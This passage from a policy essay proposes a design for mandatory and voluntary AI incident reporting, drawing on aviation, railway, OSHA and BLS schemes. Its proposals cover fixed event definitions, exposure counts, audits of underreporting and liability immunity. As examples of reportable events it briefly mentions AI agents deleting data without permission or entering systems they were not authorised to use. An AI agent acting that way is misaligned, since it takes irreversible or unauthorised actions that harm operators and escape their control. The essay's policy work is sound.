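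A neutral host does not guarantee success. NASA runs a confidential scheme for US railways modelled on its aviation scheme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the aviation regulator's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

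*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, a standards institute that does not enforce rules. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. To attract reports, it could give earlier or fuller access to the data to contributors who let other contributors see redacted versions of their reports. That might work for near misses, but a company that wanted to hide a serious incident could choose not to join.

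The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to receive mandatory reports of harm, a body like NIST to collect voluntary reports of near misses, and a statistics office to publish the rates. Companies could send every report to a single contact point, which would pass it to the right agency. The US Coast Guard runs a contact point like this for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies.

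### A minimum design for AI

A law could combine six requirements that already exist in some form elsewhere. All six can be met without publishing an engineer's name or a detailed description of a security flaw.

**Fixed definitions of reportable events.** The law or its regulations should list events that a company can recognise without judging how serious they are, such as an agent deleting data without permission or entering a system its operator had not authorised it to use. Vague terms make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers facing unclear rules told the US road safety agency that faults were not defects or were unrelated to safety. One company later recalled its cars for the faults it had denied.

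AI systems will fail in ways that a fixed list doesn't cover, so the regulator can add an "other serious event" category and revise the list on a set date. It should then mark the break in the figures, as BLS does when its categories change. BLS's online tools don't let users run a series across such a break.

**Mandatory exposure figures.** Developers should report how many tasks their agents performed, and preferably how many of those tasks carried the relevant risk. OSHA already publishes the total hours worked at each named workplace, even though this tells competitors something about the size of a business. Developers may object that task counts are trade secrets, since rivals could use them to track a product's growth. The counts could be rounded, which distorts the incident rate much less than rounding the number of incidents. Reporting 1.43 billion tasks as 1.4 billion changes the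 rate by about 2%, while reporting four incidents as five changes it by 25%.

A company with no incidents to report should have to say so and state how much its AI system was used. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to file a report. Employers already do this routinely for workplace injuries: about 43% of the workplaces that sent OSHA summaries for 2024 had recorded none. A careless company might still enter zero without checking. Requiring a manager to sign the statement would make that riskier, and auditors could start with companies that report zero incidents despite heavy use.

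**Audits of the reporting fraction.** Independent auditors should check a sample of each developer's logs and customer complaints for incidents that it failed to report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from a think tank on AI policy, also suggests using auditors approved by regulators to detect misreporting. An audit could change the comparison between A and B considerably:

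| | Reports per billion tasks | Share reported, according to the audit | Estimated incidents per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Developer B | 10 | 80% | 12.5 |

B's reported rate is twice A's, but its estimated incident rate is only 25% higher. Without the audit, A would benefit from failing to report half its incidents.

Auditing the logs raises a serious privacy objection, because they contain customers' private documents and conversations. Auditors could work inside the developer's systems, search for particular actions such as deletions, and take away only the counts. They would still miss incidents that left no trace in the logs or complaints. BLS has had difficulty measuring its own undercount, which suggests that the regulator should publish a range for the reporting fraction instead of a single number.

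**The law should require the regulator to publish specific figures by a set date.** These should include incidents by type, exposure, the number of companies that filed, and the estimated reporting fraction. For frontier developers, the law should require these figures for each company, since totals would either be too vague or let readers work out individual companies' figures. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain causes before they have finished investigating. The regulator can avoid this by publishing counts first and causes later. BLS releases injury rates by industry every year but case details only every two years, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors.

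**Immunity that does not depend on secrecy.** The law should stop courts from using a company's report as evidence against it, and protect employees who report honest mistakes, whether or not the figures are published. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. The survey recorded only what physicians expected to do, but their concern was lawsuits, and a yearly count could be published without giving lawyers the underlying reports. Victims could still sue using other evidence, as they can under CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law. A company that failed to report would get no protection.

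A published count helps lawyers find cases against developers even if the reports stay out of court. No safe harbour can remove that risk completely without also taking away victims' rights. But a count does not reveal who was harmed or what the engineers knew, so a lawyer would still have to find a victim and prove what went wrong.
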